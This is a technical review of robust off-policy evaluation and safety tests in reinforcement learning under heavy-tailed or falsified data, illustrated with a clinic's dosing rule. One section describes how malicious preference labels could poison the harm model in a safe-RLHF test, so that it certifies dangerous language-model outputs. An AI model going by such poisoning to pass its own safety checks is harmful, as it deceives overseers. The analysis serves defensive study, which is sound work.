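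When the data are heavy-tailed but have a finite variance, the unavoidable error is of order σ√ε. A genuine distribution can have a share ε of its values about σ/√ε above the rest, and these contribute σ√ε to the mean. If a file contains such values, nobody can tell whether they are genuine. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, proved that a variant of the trimmed mean does as well as any method can here. The survey *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) counts this resistance to false data as an important advantage over other estimators that are equally accurate on genuine heavy-tailed data.

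When 1 per cent of the records are false, σ√ε is 0.045 in the two-meal clinic and 0.19 in the four-meal clinic. For ten meals a day, with every return equal to 0.5, it is 1.6, more than any policy can return.

### ROAM and ROOM

Zhu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, brought median-of-means into off-policy evaluation to handle heavy-tailed rewards, such as those from stock markets, rather than an attacker. Their theory assumes that every record is genuine and that the average of |R|ᵖ is finite for some p above 1 and at most 2, where R is the reward, so the rewards may have infinite variance.

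Their evaluation method, ROAM, has four steps:

1. Split the trajectories into K separate parts.
2. On each part, run an ordinary direct method, which fits a value function q(s, a) for πe.
3. For each state and action, take the median of the K fitted values.
4. Average these medians over the starting states and the actions that πe would choose.

Another version uses marginal importance sampling, which weights each recorded step by how often πe reaches that state and action, divided by how often πb does. It then takes the median of the K weighted averages. This avoids multiplying ratios along a trajectory. In the clinic, a high dose has a ratio of 3 however many meals there are, provided the two rules lead to that blood sugar equally often. But the clinic has to estimate how often πe would reach each state, and an error in that estimate adds to the error in the result.

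For a given δ, Zhu and colleagues set K to 8 ln(2/δ), rounded up, which is 30 groups at δ = 0.05. Apart from the error in the estimated ratios, the result differs from J(πe) by an amount proportional to the largest ratio times (ln(1/δ)/n)^{1−1/p}. With an ordinary average, the error would grow as a power of 1/δ.

The Cartpole test of ROAM used 100 episodes, with zero-mean, heavy-tailed noise added to the rewards. The behaviour policy followed the evaluation policy 95 per cent of the time and otherwise acted at random. ROAM was more accurate than the ordinary direct method, though its advantage shrank as the tails became lighter. Averaging the K estimates from the split data instead of taking their median did not help, so the gain came from the median and not from the splitting. The most accurate version took a median in every round of fitting. Across the evaluation tests, the robust methods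 reduced the typical error by a factor of 1.5 to 30.

These tests are easier than an attack because the noise averages zero and so doesn't favour any policy. An attacker would push the rewards in one direction. The tests are also easier because the two policies were so similar that no action was more than 1.053 times as likely under πe as under πb. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about files in which a few trajectories have enormous weights.

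Zhu and colleagues also tried bootstrap samples instead of separate parts and got about the same accuracy. Bootstrap samples would be a poor choice against false records, because a full-size sample contains any given trajectory with probability 63 per cent. A single false trajectory would therefore get into most of the K estimates.

ROOM applies the same idea to learning a policy. It learns K value functions from separate parts of the data and chooses the action with the highest median value across them. A more cautious version replaces the median with a lower quantile, which penalises actions on which the K functions disagree. On standard robot-control datasets with added noise, the same algorithms scored about 1.3 to 3 times as high with ROOM as without it.

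### Heavy tails and false records together

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exact Policy Recovery in Offline RL* that the trimmed mean achieves the best possible order of error for estimating a mean when an attacker can alter a share ε of the rewards and transitions in any way. The result again allows the genuine rewards to have infinite variance.

A general inequality shows how large that error has to be. If the average of |X|ᵖ is 1, a share ε of the values can contribute at most ε^{1−1/p} to the mean, and an attacker could use false values to imitate or conceal a contribution of that size. With ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.10 for p = 2, 0.22 for p = 1.5 and 0.66 for p = 1.1, so an attacker can shift the mean further without detection when the genuine values have heavier tails.

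Chen and colleagues then use the trimmed mean to estimate values in pessimistic value iteration. Like the robust value iteration of 2021, this algorithm subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from every estimate. They set the allowance using the trimmed mean's error bound. Part of the allowance remains even with unlimited data, which seems to imply that any corruption prevents the algorithm from finding the best policy.

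Chen and colleagues show that, with enough data, the algorithm still finds a policy with the best possible return if the lasting error is smaller than the action gap. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the next best.

For example, in the earlier table of blood sugar ranges and doses, with 150 records for each pair, an attacker with 30 false records could change the difference between two doses' average rewards by at most 0.2. That was enough to reverse the order of two doses whose average rewards were 0.1 apart, but the order would not have changed if the gap had been 0.3. The clinic does not know the true gap and has to estimate it from the same suspect file. Even if the condition holds, it shows only that the learned policy is the best available, and the clinic still does not know how high that policy's return is.

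### Evaluation from one continuing stream

The methods above divide the data into independent parts. A glucose monitor attached to one patient instead produces a continuing stream in which each reading depends on the last. Liu, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Online Estimation and Inference for Robust Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, process such a stream record by record. Ordinary methods fit a value function by minimising squared errors, so a reward that is a thousand times too large pulls a thousand times as hard. Liu and colleagues use a smoothed Huber loss,

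f(x) = τ²(√(1 + (x/τ)²) − 1),

which is close to x²/2 for small errors and grows only in proportion to |x| for large ones. With the threshold τ at 2, an error of 1 pulls on the fit with a force of 0.89, an error of 10 with 1.96, and an error of 1,000 with almost exactly 2.

A fixed threshold would leave a lasting bias when rewards are skewed, so the threshold changes as data accumulate. The method also produces confidence intervals for the value function of the policy that produces the data stream. These intervals are asymptotic, so their error rate approaches the stated level as the stream gets longer but is not guaranteed at any particular length.

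Correlation makes it harder to separate false values from genuine ones. A patient with an infection may have high readings for days, and trimming could remove this cluster of genuine extremes. Neighbouring groups in median-of-means may also err in the same direction, so more than half of them can be wrong at once. A thousand consecutive readings may contain only as much information as a few dozen independent ones.

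Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, dealt with this by keeping only every τ-th record, where τ is now a number of steps, and applying median-of-means to the records kept. τ depends on the mixing time, the number of steps the process needs to come close to its long-run behaviour from any starting state. For a stream of 150,000 meals with a mixing time of three meals and δ = 0.05, their formula keeps one record in 73, or about 2,055. The error is of the order of √ε + √(τ ln(N/δ)/N), where N is the original number of records.

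Thinning works because, under Huber contamination, chance determines which rewards are false. The trimmed-mean literature now more often assumes an adversary who sees the whole sample before choosing which rewards to falsify, as *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) explains. If such an adversary knew which 2,055 records the clinic would keep, it could falsify all of them by changing 1.4 per cent of the stream.

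Maity and Mitra use the estimator in temporal-difference (TD) learning, which moves the predicted value of each state slightly toward the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state. They prove that without protection, an attacker can make the predictions converge to anything by choosing large enough false rewards, even if ε is tiny. Robust-TD replaces the latest reward's contribution to the update with a robust estimate from all past rewards. If that estimate is implausibly large, Robust-TD sets it to zero.

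After T steps, the average squared error of Robust-TD is on the order of 1/T + ε, up to logarithms and problem-dependent factors. The lasting error is therefore on the order of √ε, regardless of the size of the false rewards. Maity and Mitra also prove a matching limit, showing that for any method there is a problem in which the error in the value function is at least a constant times ρ√ε/(1 − γ) with probability at least one half, where ρ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The intervals of Liu and colleagues can therefore keep narrowing and remain valid only if the share of false rewards shrinks as the stream grows.

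When 1 per cent of the rewards are false and the mixing time is three meals, the theorem on the thinned median-of-means applies only to streams of more than 800,000 meals. It never applies if ε is above 1/48, or about 2 per cent. The method may work with far less data, but the proof does not cover that case.

### Q-learning with false rewards

Robust-TD evaluates the policy that chooses the actions. Q-learning can use data from a different policy because it estimates each action's value assuming that the best available action follows. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) added a trimmed mean to a version of Q-learning that receives data on every state–action pair at every step. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, Maity and Mitra (2026) study the more realistic case where each step provides data on only one pair.

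Their algorithm keeps a separate list of rewards for each pair. It uses one half of the list to set an upper and a lower cutoff, and the other half to compute the average. The lasting error is at most of the order of σ√ε/(λ(1 − γ)), where λ is the share of steps spent on the least visited pair. They also prove that no method can do better than the order of σ√ε/(1 − γ), which does not contain λ. In the table of 20 range-dose pairs, λ is at most 0.05, so the two results differ by a factor of at least 20.

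A later paper by the same researchers, *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026), removes this factor. Its algorithm collects a long batch of data, computes a robust estimate for every state-action pair, and then updates all the values together. For a million steps and γ = 0.9, it makes 277 updates instead of a million. Each update is less noisy, and the lasting error from false rewards matches the limit.

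This result is consistent with the 2021 limit of dHε, which comes from the case where an attacker concentrates all the false records on one pair. Under Huber contamination, the attacker chooses what to insert but not when, so every pair has about the same share of false rewards. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026), which combines data from many sources, explicitly states a similar requirement that, for every pair, less than a share ε of the sources supplying data on it be unreliable. A clinic whose errors all concern one rarely used drug would not meet this requirement.

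Batching also handles false next states. Maity and Mitra can limit the resulting error to the order of ε instead of √ε by keeping every state's value within known limits. Their algorithm replaces any value outside those limits with the nearest limit, so each false entry can shift an average only by a limited amount.

All these Q-learning algorithms need ε, or an upper limit on it, as an input. The guarantee depends on the value supplied, so a clinic that states 4 per cent when the truth is 1 per cent doubles the error bound. The exception is when rewards have no random variation. Every genuine record of a pair then contains the same reward, and Maity and Mitra note that a plain median recovers it exactly as long as most of the records are genuine.

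In simulations with 100 states and 40 actions, Maity and Mitra set false rewards to −10⁶. Ordinary Q-learning failed even when 0.1 per cent of the data were false, while the batched algorithm stayed near the correct values even at ε = 0.2. However, their formula for the trimming share gives more than 100 per cent at that level, so they must have used a different share in the simulation.

### When the extreme values are the genuine ones

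Trimming rewards separately for each pair does not involve importance weights. Trimming weighted returns does more damage, because the largest values belong to the trajectories that πe would often produce and πb seldom did. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* clips extreme values instead of discarding them. The share clipped at each end is 8ε + 24 ln(4/δ)/n, which is 15 per cent for 1,500 records, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The version in the July 2026 batching paper, which also allows for random variation in the number of false records, gives 63 per cent, so the clinic could not use it on a file this small.

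The table shows the effect of such clipping on genuine data from clinics with different numbers of meals. Every day has a return of 0.5, and the days occur in exactly the expected proportions.

| Meals a day | True J(πe) | Estimate, 1 per cent clipped at each end | Estimate, 15 per cent clipped at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

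With ten meals, about 83 per cent of the new rule's value comes from days with five or more high doses, which make up about 3 per cent of the file. Clipping at 15 per cent gives each of these days no more weight than a day with three high doses. The error is at least in the safe direction, since the clinic would wrongly reject a good policy rather than accept a bad one. Smooth weight corrections have the same drawback, but analysts choose their strength to balance bias against chance error. Here, the share of false records determines how much to trim, regardless of how much of the value lies in the tail.

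With WIS, the median can be too high, which is the dangerous direction. Suppose the two-meal clinic divides its 1,500 genuine days into 150 groups of ten, so that it can withstand 74 false ones, and takes the median of the groups' WIS estimates. About two thirds of the groups contain no day with two high doses, so their estimates don't reflect how badly such days turn out. The median is about 0.56, although J(πe) is 0.44 and J(πb) is 0.52, so the worse rule looks better even when no records are false. The median of the groups' IS estimates would be about 0.435, close to the true value of 0.44.

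### A lower bound for a different policy

Only ROAM gives a lower bound on the return of a chosen policy other than the one that logged the data. Liu and colleagues' intervals and Robust-TD both apply to the policy that logged the data. The Q-learning papers and Chen and colleagues' work concern the best policy, and their error bounds contain unspecified constants.

Zhu and colleagues propose using a lower quantile of the K return estimates as the bound, such as the 5 per cent quantile for a 95 per cent lower bound. This requires each estimate to be at or below J(πe) at least half the time. Being unbiased is not enough, because an unbiased estimate can still lie above the true value most of the time. IS estimates usually meet the condition when the weights are very uneven, since most groups lack the rare large values.

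If the condition holds, the quantile is far more cautious than its stated confidence level. The probability that the lowest of 30 independent estimates exceeds J(πe) is at most about one in a billion. This extra caution can also protect against false records, though Zhu and colleagues do not consider this use. Ten false trajectories can corrupt at most ten groups. For the lowest estimate to exceed J(πe) after such an attack, the other 20 groups must all have been too high by chance, so at most ten of the original 30 estimates can have been at or below J(πe), which has a probability of at most 4.9 per cent. The lowest of the 30 estimates is therefore a valid 95 per cent lower bound even if an attacker picks the ten trajectories after reading the file, and however large their weights are.

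In the two-meal clinic, with 50 days in each group, this bound would typically be about 0.31 on genuine data. The Hoeffding bound on the same file is 0.16 and does not protect against false weights. With returns of 0.5, the group-based bound would be about 0.2 for four meals a day and 0.05 for ten, because the lowest group usually happens to miss the rare days.

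## How much improvement can still be certified

A bound that withstands false records is usually lower on genuine data too, so a clinic that uses one needs a better new policy to pass its safety test. For a clipped importance sampling (IS) test, the necessary improvement can be calculated by adding a few terms. Ozisik and Thomas give the terms but do not add them, so the totals below are calculated from their formulas and are not results from their paper.

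### The price of a clipped test

Let s(n) again stand for √(ln(1/δ)/2n). The test accepts πe if the average clipped weighted return, minus c·s(n), is at least J(πb) + α.

Clipping lowers a trajectory's contribution from wg to cg whenever its weight w exceeds c. The average therefore has an expected value of J(πe) minus the clipping loss, which is the average of (w − c)g over the trajectories with w above c, multiplied by their share of the file. The margin α must cover the most that k false trajectories can add to the bound, which is c(s(n) − s(n + k) + k/(n + k)). On average, then, πe passes only if

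J(πe) − J(πb) > clipping loss + c·s(n) + c(s(n) − s(n + k) + k/(n + k)).

With n = 1,500, δ = 0.05 and c = 3, and leaving the clipping loss aside, the requirement is:

| False trajectories allowed for, k | Chance term | Margin α | Required improvement | Highest J(πb) that leaves room for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.905 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.020 | 0.115 | 0.885 |
| 50 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.193 | 0.807 |
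| 150 | 0.095 | 0.277 | 0.372 | 0.628 |

The last column matters because no expected return can exceed 1. If J(πb) is already 0.85 and the clinic allows for 50 false trajectories, πe would need an expected return of 1.043, so no policy can pass on average. A perfect policy could still pass by luck, but in at most about 12 per cent of files. In the 2020 grid-world, where J(πb) was 0.797, πe would need 0.990.

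A policy that only just meets the requirement will fail about half the time. To pass in 95 per cent of files, it needs a further margin for chance variation, which is at most 0.095 by Hoeffding's inequality. In the two-meal clinic, where the clipped values vary little, a margin of about 0.015 is enough. An attacker who wants a good policy to fail can add 50 days with a return of 0, but this lowers an average of 0.6 by only about 0.02.

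### When clipping helps twice and when it does not

Lowering the clipping threshold c reduces the chance term and the margin, but it may increase the clipping loss. A small reduction in c lowers the chance term by s(n) times the reduction. It raises the clipping loss by the reduction times the share of trajectories with weights above c, times the average return of those trajectories. With 1,500 trajectories, s(n) is 3.2 per cent, so lowering c makes the bound both tighter and harder to attack as long as the share times the average return is below 3.2 per cent.

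In the original two-meal clinic, multiplying 4 per cent of days by a return of 0.2 gives a product of only 0.8 per cent. This is why a threshold of about 3 improved both the bound and its resistance to corruption there.

Now suppose that high doses help patients. The return is 0.3 on days with two low doses, 0.6 on mixed days and 0.9 on days with two high doses. The probabilities are the same as before, so J(πb) is 0.42 and J(πe) is 0.66, a true improvement of 0.24. The product is 3.6 per cent, so clipping loosens the bound. A threshold of 3 has a clipping loss of 0.216, which is nine tenths of the improvement. The weights are the same in both cases, so a clinic can't tell from the weights alone whether clipping will loosen the bound.

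Allowing for 50 false trajectories raises the saving from 3.2 to 6.4 per cent. The clinic should then lower c to 1.5, but this reduces the expected average to 0.39, which is below J(πb) even before the test subtracts anything. In this case the test cannot accept the new rule at any threshold, although the rule is much better.

### What remains with unlimited data

More data can reduce the chance term to almost nothing, but the corruption term does not shrink if the share of false records, ε, stays the same. With c = 3 and ε = 1 per cent, the required improvement falls from 0.125 with 1,500 genuine trajectories to 0.060 with 15,000 and 0.040 with 150,000. It never falls below cε, which is 0.03 here. A tighter inequality than Hoeffding's would approach this limit with fewer trajectories but would not lower it.

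For the improved rule in the two-meal clinic, the best choice is usually not to clip at all, which means setting c to the largest weight, 9. The number of days it takes to certify the improvement of 0.24 on average then depends heavily on ε:

| Share of false records allowed for | Genuine days needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,100 |
| 1 per cent | 5,400 |
| 2 per cent | 34,000 |
| 2.7 per cent or more | no number is enough |

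More genuine data allow a higher threshold c, but with a fixed share of false records the clinic eventually has to stop raising it, because cε rises too. If the clinic clips weighted returns instead of weights, the smallest sum of clipping loss and cε equals the amount that the top ε of weighted returns contributes to J(πe). With ε at 1 per cent and a return of 0.5 every day, this amount is 0.045 for two meals a day, 0.12 for four and 0.33 for ten. In the ten-meal clinic, the bound would therefore stay at or below 0.17 for a rule whose expected return is 0.5.

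If false records may have replaced true ones, the same file could have come from a rule with an expected return of 0.17, with someone raising the returns on those days from 0 to 0.5. So no other test can avoid this loss.

### Why the file does not reveal ε

All these calculations take k or ε as given, and in general the clinic cannot estimate either from the file. Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, give a simple example. In it, 10 per cent of the records show a success and the rest a failure. The true success rate could be 10 per cent, with every record genuine, or zero, with 10 per cent of the records false. The two cases produce identical data. If the statistician cannot rule out either, a valid confidence interval must include both 0 and 0.1, so its length is at least 0.1 however many records there are.

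A clinic can detect some corruption because it knows the action probabilities under πb. In 1,500 days it expects about 60 with two high doses, give or take 8, so 50 invented ones would stand out. But data that pass this check can still contain false records. If someone changes the returns on 50 of the 60 genuine days from 0.2 to 1, the counts stay the same, but both the IS and WIS estimates of the original, harmful rule rise from 0.44 to 0.68.

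The user therefore has to choose k. As with Panacea, setting it too low weakens the guarantee, and setting it too high makes good policies fail the test. With c = 3, if the clinic allows for 10 false trajectories when there are 50, the test guarantees only that an accepted policy is at most 0.078 worse than the old one, and the clinic cannot tell this from the output. If the clinic allows for 150 when there are 10, the required improvement is 0.37 instead of 0.115.

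For simple success rates, the lower bound on the true rate is closer to the observed rate when the observed rate is high. Cho and colleagues note that at least (1 − ε)(1 − p) of the records should be failures, where p is the true success rate, because the genuine records alone supply that many. If ε is at most 10 per cent and 95 per cent of a large file are successes, p must be at least 1 − 0.05/0.9, or 0.944. With 60 per cent successes, the lower bound is 0.556. This holds only under Huber contamination, because an intruder who rewrites failures as successes could turn a true rate of 85 per cent into 95 by changing a tenth of the file.

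### Intervals that adapt to an unknown ε

Some confidence intervals remain valid for every ε up to a generous limit and get shorter when the data happen to be cleaner. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, worked out how short they can be for the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, when ε may be anything up to 5 per cent. If the analyst knows ε, the best possible length is of the order of

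1/√n + ε.

If not, it is of the order of

1/√(ln n) + 1/√(ln(1/ε)).

Halving 1/√n requires four times as many records, but halving 1/√(ln n) requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 1,500 to about five trillion. The slower rate applies even when every record is genuine, because the interval has to remain valid in case some are not.

The procedure estimates the mean by taking a low quantile of the data and adding the distance between that quantile and the centre in a normal distribution. False records can distort this estimate badly in one direction but by at most a known amount in the other, so it gives one end of the interval. Upper quantiles give the other end. The procedure repeats this for many quantiles and keeps the tightest limits.

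Luo and Gao describe their result as strictly better than a conservative interval that always assumes the worst ε, but they are comparing rates of growth. With 1,500 genuine records and 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives an adaptive interval about 1.5 standard deviations long. By the constants in the same paper, an interval around the median that always assumes 5 per cent contamination is about 0.44 standard deviations long. By this calculation, the adaptive interval would not become shorter until n exceeded 10⁴⁰. With the published constants, a user who can defend a limit of 5 per cent is better off using it.

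The method also relies on the normal distribution's thin tails, which make it hard for false records to mimic a shift in the mean without being detected. Luo and Gao show that the best length depends on the distribution's shape and is shorter for thinner tails. Weighted returns have long tails of unknown shape, or take only a few values as in the clinic, so there is little reason to expect even this slow improvement.

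Later work found a similar loss of precision in other settings. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) considers an adversary who can shift the true value behind a record but cannot change the random measurement noise. Not knowing ε still makes the interval much longer. If the noise level is also unknown, no adaptive interval can be shorter than the order of n^(−1/8) times the noise level, and halving this bound takes 256 times as much data.

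A clinic may want to bound several quantities at once, such as average blood sugar and the rate of hypoglycaemia. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* that the same logarithmic penalty applies to the joint mean of d normal quantities, with n/d in place of n. They also give evidence that computing the best confidence region would be impractically slow when d is large. Good estimators of the mean itself run quickly and do not need ε, so both problems come from bounding the estimate's error.

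### An exception in regression

Xie, Gao and Lafferty (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, found a case where not knowing ε makes almost no difference. Their model is y = βx + z, where x is a known feature, y is the measured outcome, and a share ε of the noise values z can be arbitrary. The noise must be independent of x, and in the simplest version x is also symmetric around zero.

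For each candidate β, the method multiplies the sign of every error, xβ − y, by x and averages the products. At the true β, the error is −z. Since z is independent of x, and x is positive as often as negative, the products cancel on average, however extreme the false values of z are. The interval contains every β whose average is close enough to zero. The cut-off depends only on n and the confidence level, so the analyst doesn't need to know ε. The interval's length is of the order of 1/((1 − ε)√n), so it only doubles when half the noise values are false. To handle several features, the method uses a smooth version of the sign and first removes the influence of the other features. This requires n to be large compared with the square of the number of features.

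A similar cancellation applies to the difference between two policies, J(πe) − J(πb), which is the average of (w − 1)g under πb. Because w − 1 averages zero, errors that a faulty sensor adds to the returns cancel on average if they are independent of the doses. This is a reason for optimism about some sensor faults, but it can't be used as a safety test as it stands, because the errors may still add a lot of variation and Xie and colleagues do not study policies.

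The 2020 attacker deliberately breaks the independence by attaching a perfect return to the action with the largest weight. Xie and colleagues report that if contamination affects the features as well as the outcomes, the best possible estimation error again includes a term of order ε that more data cannot remove. A clinic would therefore need to know that its errors are unrelated to the doses, which may be as hard to establish as ε.

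### A safety test for language models

Safety tests have since been applied to language models as well as treatment rules. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a safety test to this training. They use human comparisons of responses to train one model that scores helpfulness and another that scores harm. They then train a candidate language model to be helpful while keeping its harm score low, and test it on held-out prompts. The algorithm returns the candidate only if an upper confidence bound on its average harm score is low enough. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution.

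The candidate can answer the held-back prompts itself, so the test needs no importance weights. A single false prompt among 4,000, the number in one of the experiments, therefore has a weight of only 1/4,000. But with 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, the allowance for chance in the Student's t-test is also small, about 0.02 standard deviations of the harm score. Replacing 1 per cent of the prompts with harmless ones that score two standard deviations lower would offset the whole allowance.

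The proof assumes that the prompts are independent and come from the same distribution as the prompts in actual use, and that the average score is normally distributed. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, which would weaken the guarantee. They mention that Hoeffding's inequality can replace the normality assumption when scores are bounded. Their theorem does not account for false prompts or labels.

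Labels are the more serious weakness. The guarantee applies to the harm model's score, and that model learned from human judgements about which of two responses was more harmful. If enough of those judgements about some topic are wrong or malicious, the harm model may give dangerous responses low scores, and the test will then certify them with high confidence. Testing on more prompts would only tighten the bound on the wrong score.

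In 30 trials with a small model, the algorithm never returned an unsafe policy by this measure. That is consistent with a failure rate as high as 9.5 per cent, just under the 10 per cent allowed. But every candidate passed the test, so the trials do not show whether it would have rejected an unsafe one.

### Intervals that add synthetic data

A clinic with few records of the actions that πe is likely to take can train a generative model on its data to produce artificial trajectories. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) constructs confidence intervals from both real and artificial trajectories, assuming that the artificial ones may be biased.

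One of their two methods gives an interval for patients who start in a particular state, and the other for the average over all starting states. Both use real returns to correct the artificial ones. The second draws on prediction-powered inference, which averages predictions over a large dataset and then adds the average difference between the true values and the predictions on a small measured set. If the artificial returns average 0.9 for a rule whose expected return is 0.44, the real records should give a correction of about −0.46. A poor generative model therefore widens the interval but does not move its centre in the long run.

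The correction is only as reliable as the real data. Real trajectories from πb still need importance weights to represent πe, so one false record with a very large weight can distort an unclipped correction as badly as it distorts an IS estimate. Mandyam and colleagues tested their intervals on simulations of stock control, robots and sepsis treatment and on real hospital records. The intervals covered the true values and were at least as tight as those from real data alone. Mandyam and colleagues prove that the intervals are valid for genuine records, in some cases only as the number of records grows, but do not claim protection against false ones.

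### What a user can do

The clinic can reduce the corruption term without clipping if it checks the records with the largest weights against an independent source, such as the pump's own memory or the pharmacy's accounts. In the two-meal example with the improved rule, the clinic would check every day with two high doses. The unchecked days have weights of at most 1.5, so each false one can add only a sixth as much as before. If 1 per cent of the file may be false, the clinic then needs about 2,400 days instead of 5,400 to certify the improvement, and has to check about 100 of them. Choosing records by weight rather than by return also avoids the bias that arises when reviewers correct only the results they dislike.

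Another option is to fully verify a random subset of the records and compute the bound from that subset alone. This removes the corruption term but makes the chance term larger. By the formula above, 1,500 genuine trajectories with an allowance for 10 false ones give the same bound as about 1,020 verified trajectories. The equivalent number falls to 360 with an allowance for 50 and to 100 with an allowance for 150. If 1 per cent of an unverified file may be false, the file never gives a better bound than about 15,000 verified trajectories, however large it gets.

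Whatever the clinic checks, it can report the bound for several values of k instead of defending one. Suppose the file has 1,500 trajectories in total, c is 3, the clipped estimate is 0.60 and J(πb) is 0.42. If k of the 1,500 are false, only 1,500 − k are genuine, which changes the earlier figures slightly:

| False trajectories in the file | Lower bound on J(πe) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 |
| 10 | 0.485 |
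| 50 | 0.404 |
| 150 | 0.200 |

The bound stays at or above 0.42 up to k = 41. All the rows use the same estimate and the same allowance for chance, so reporting several of them does not increase the risk of error, provided the clinic fixes c in advance and doesn't recompute it for each k.

The reader of such a table needs to judge only whether 41 false trajectories are plausible, and a random check can help. If 30 of the 1,500 were false, a random sample of 150 would miss all of them only about 4 per cent of the time. A clinic that checks 150 and finds none false can therefore be fairly confident that there are fewer than 30, and accept the new rule. The bound has a 5 per cent risk of being wrong and the check about 4 per cent, so the chance that either is wrong is at most about 9 per cent.
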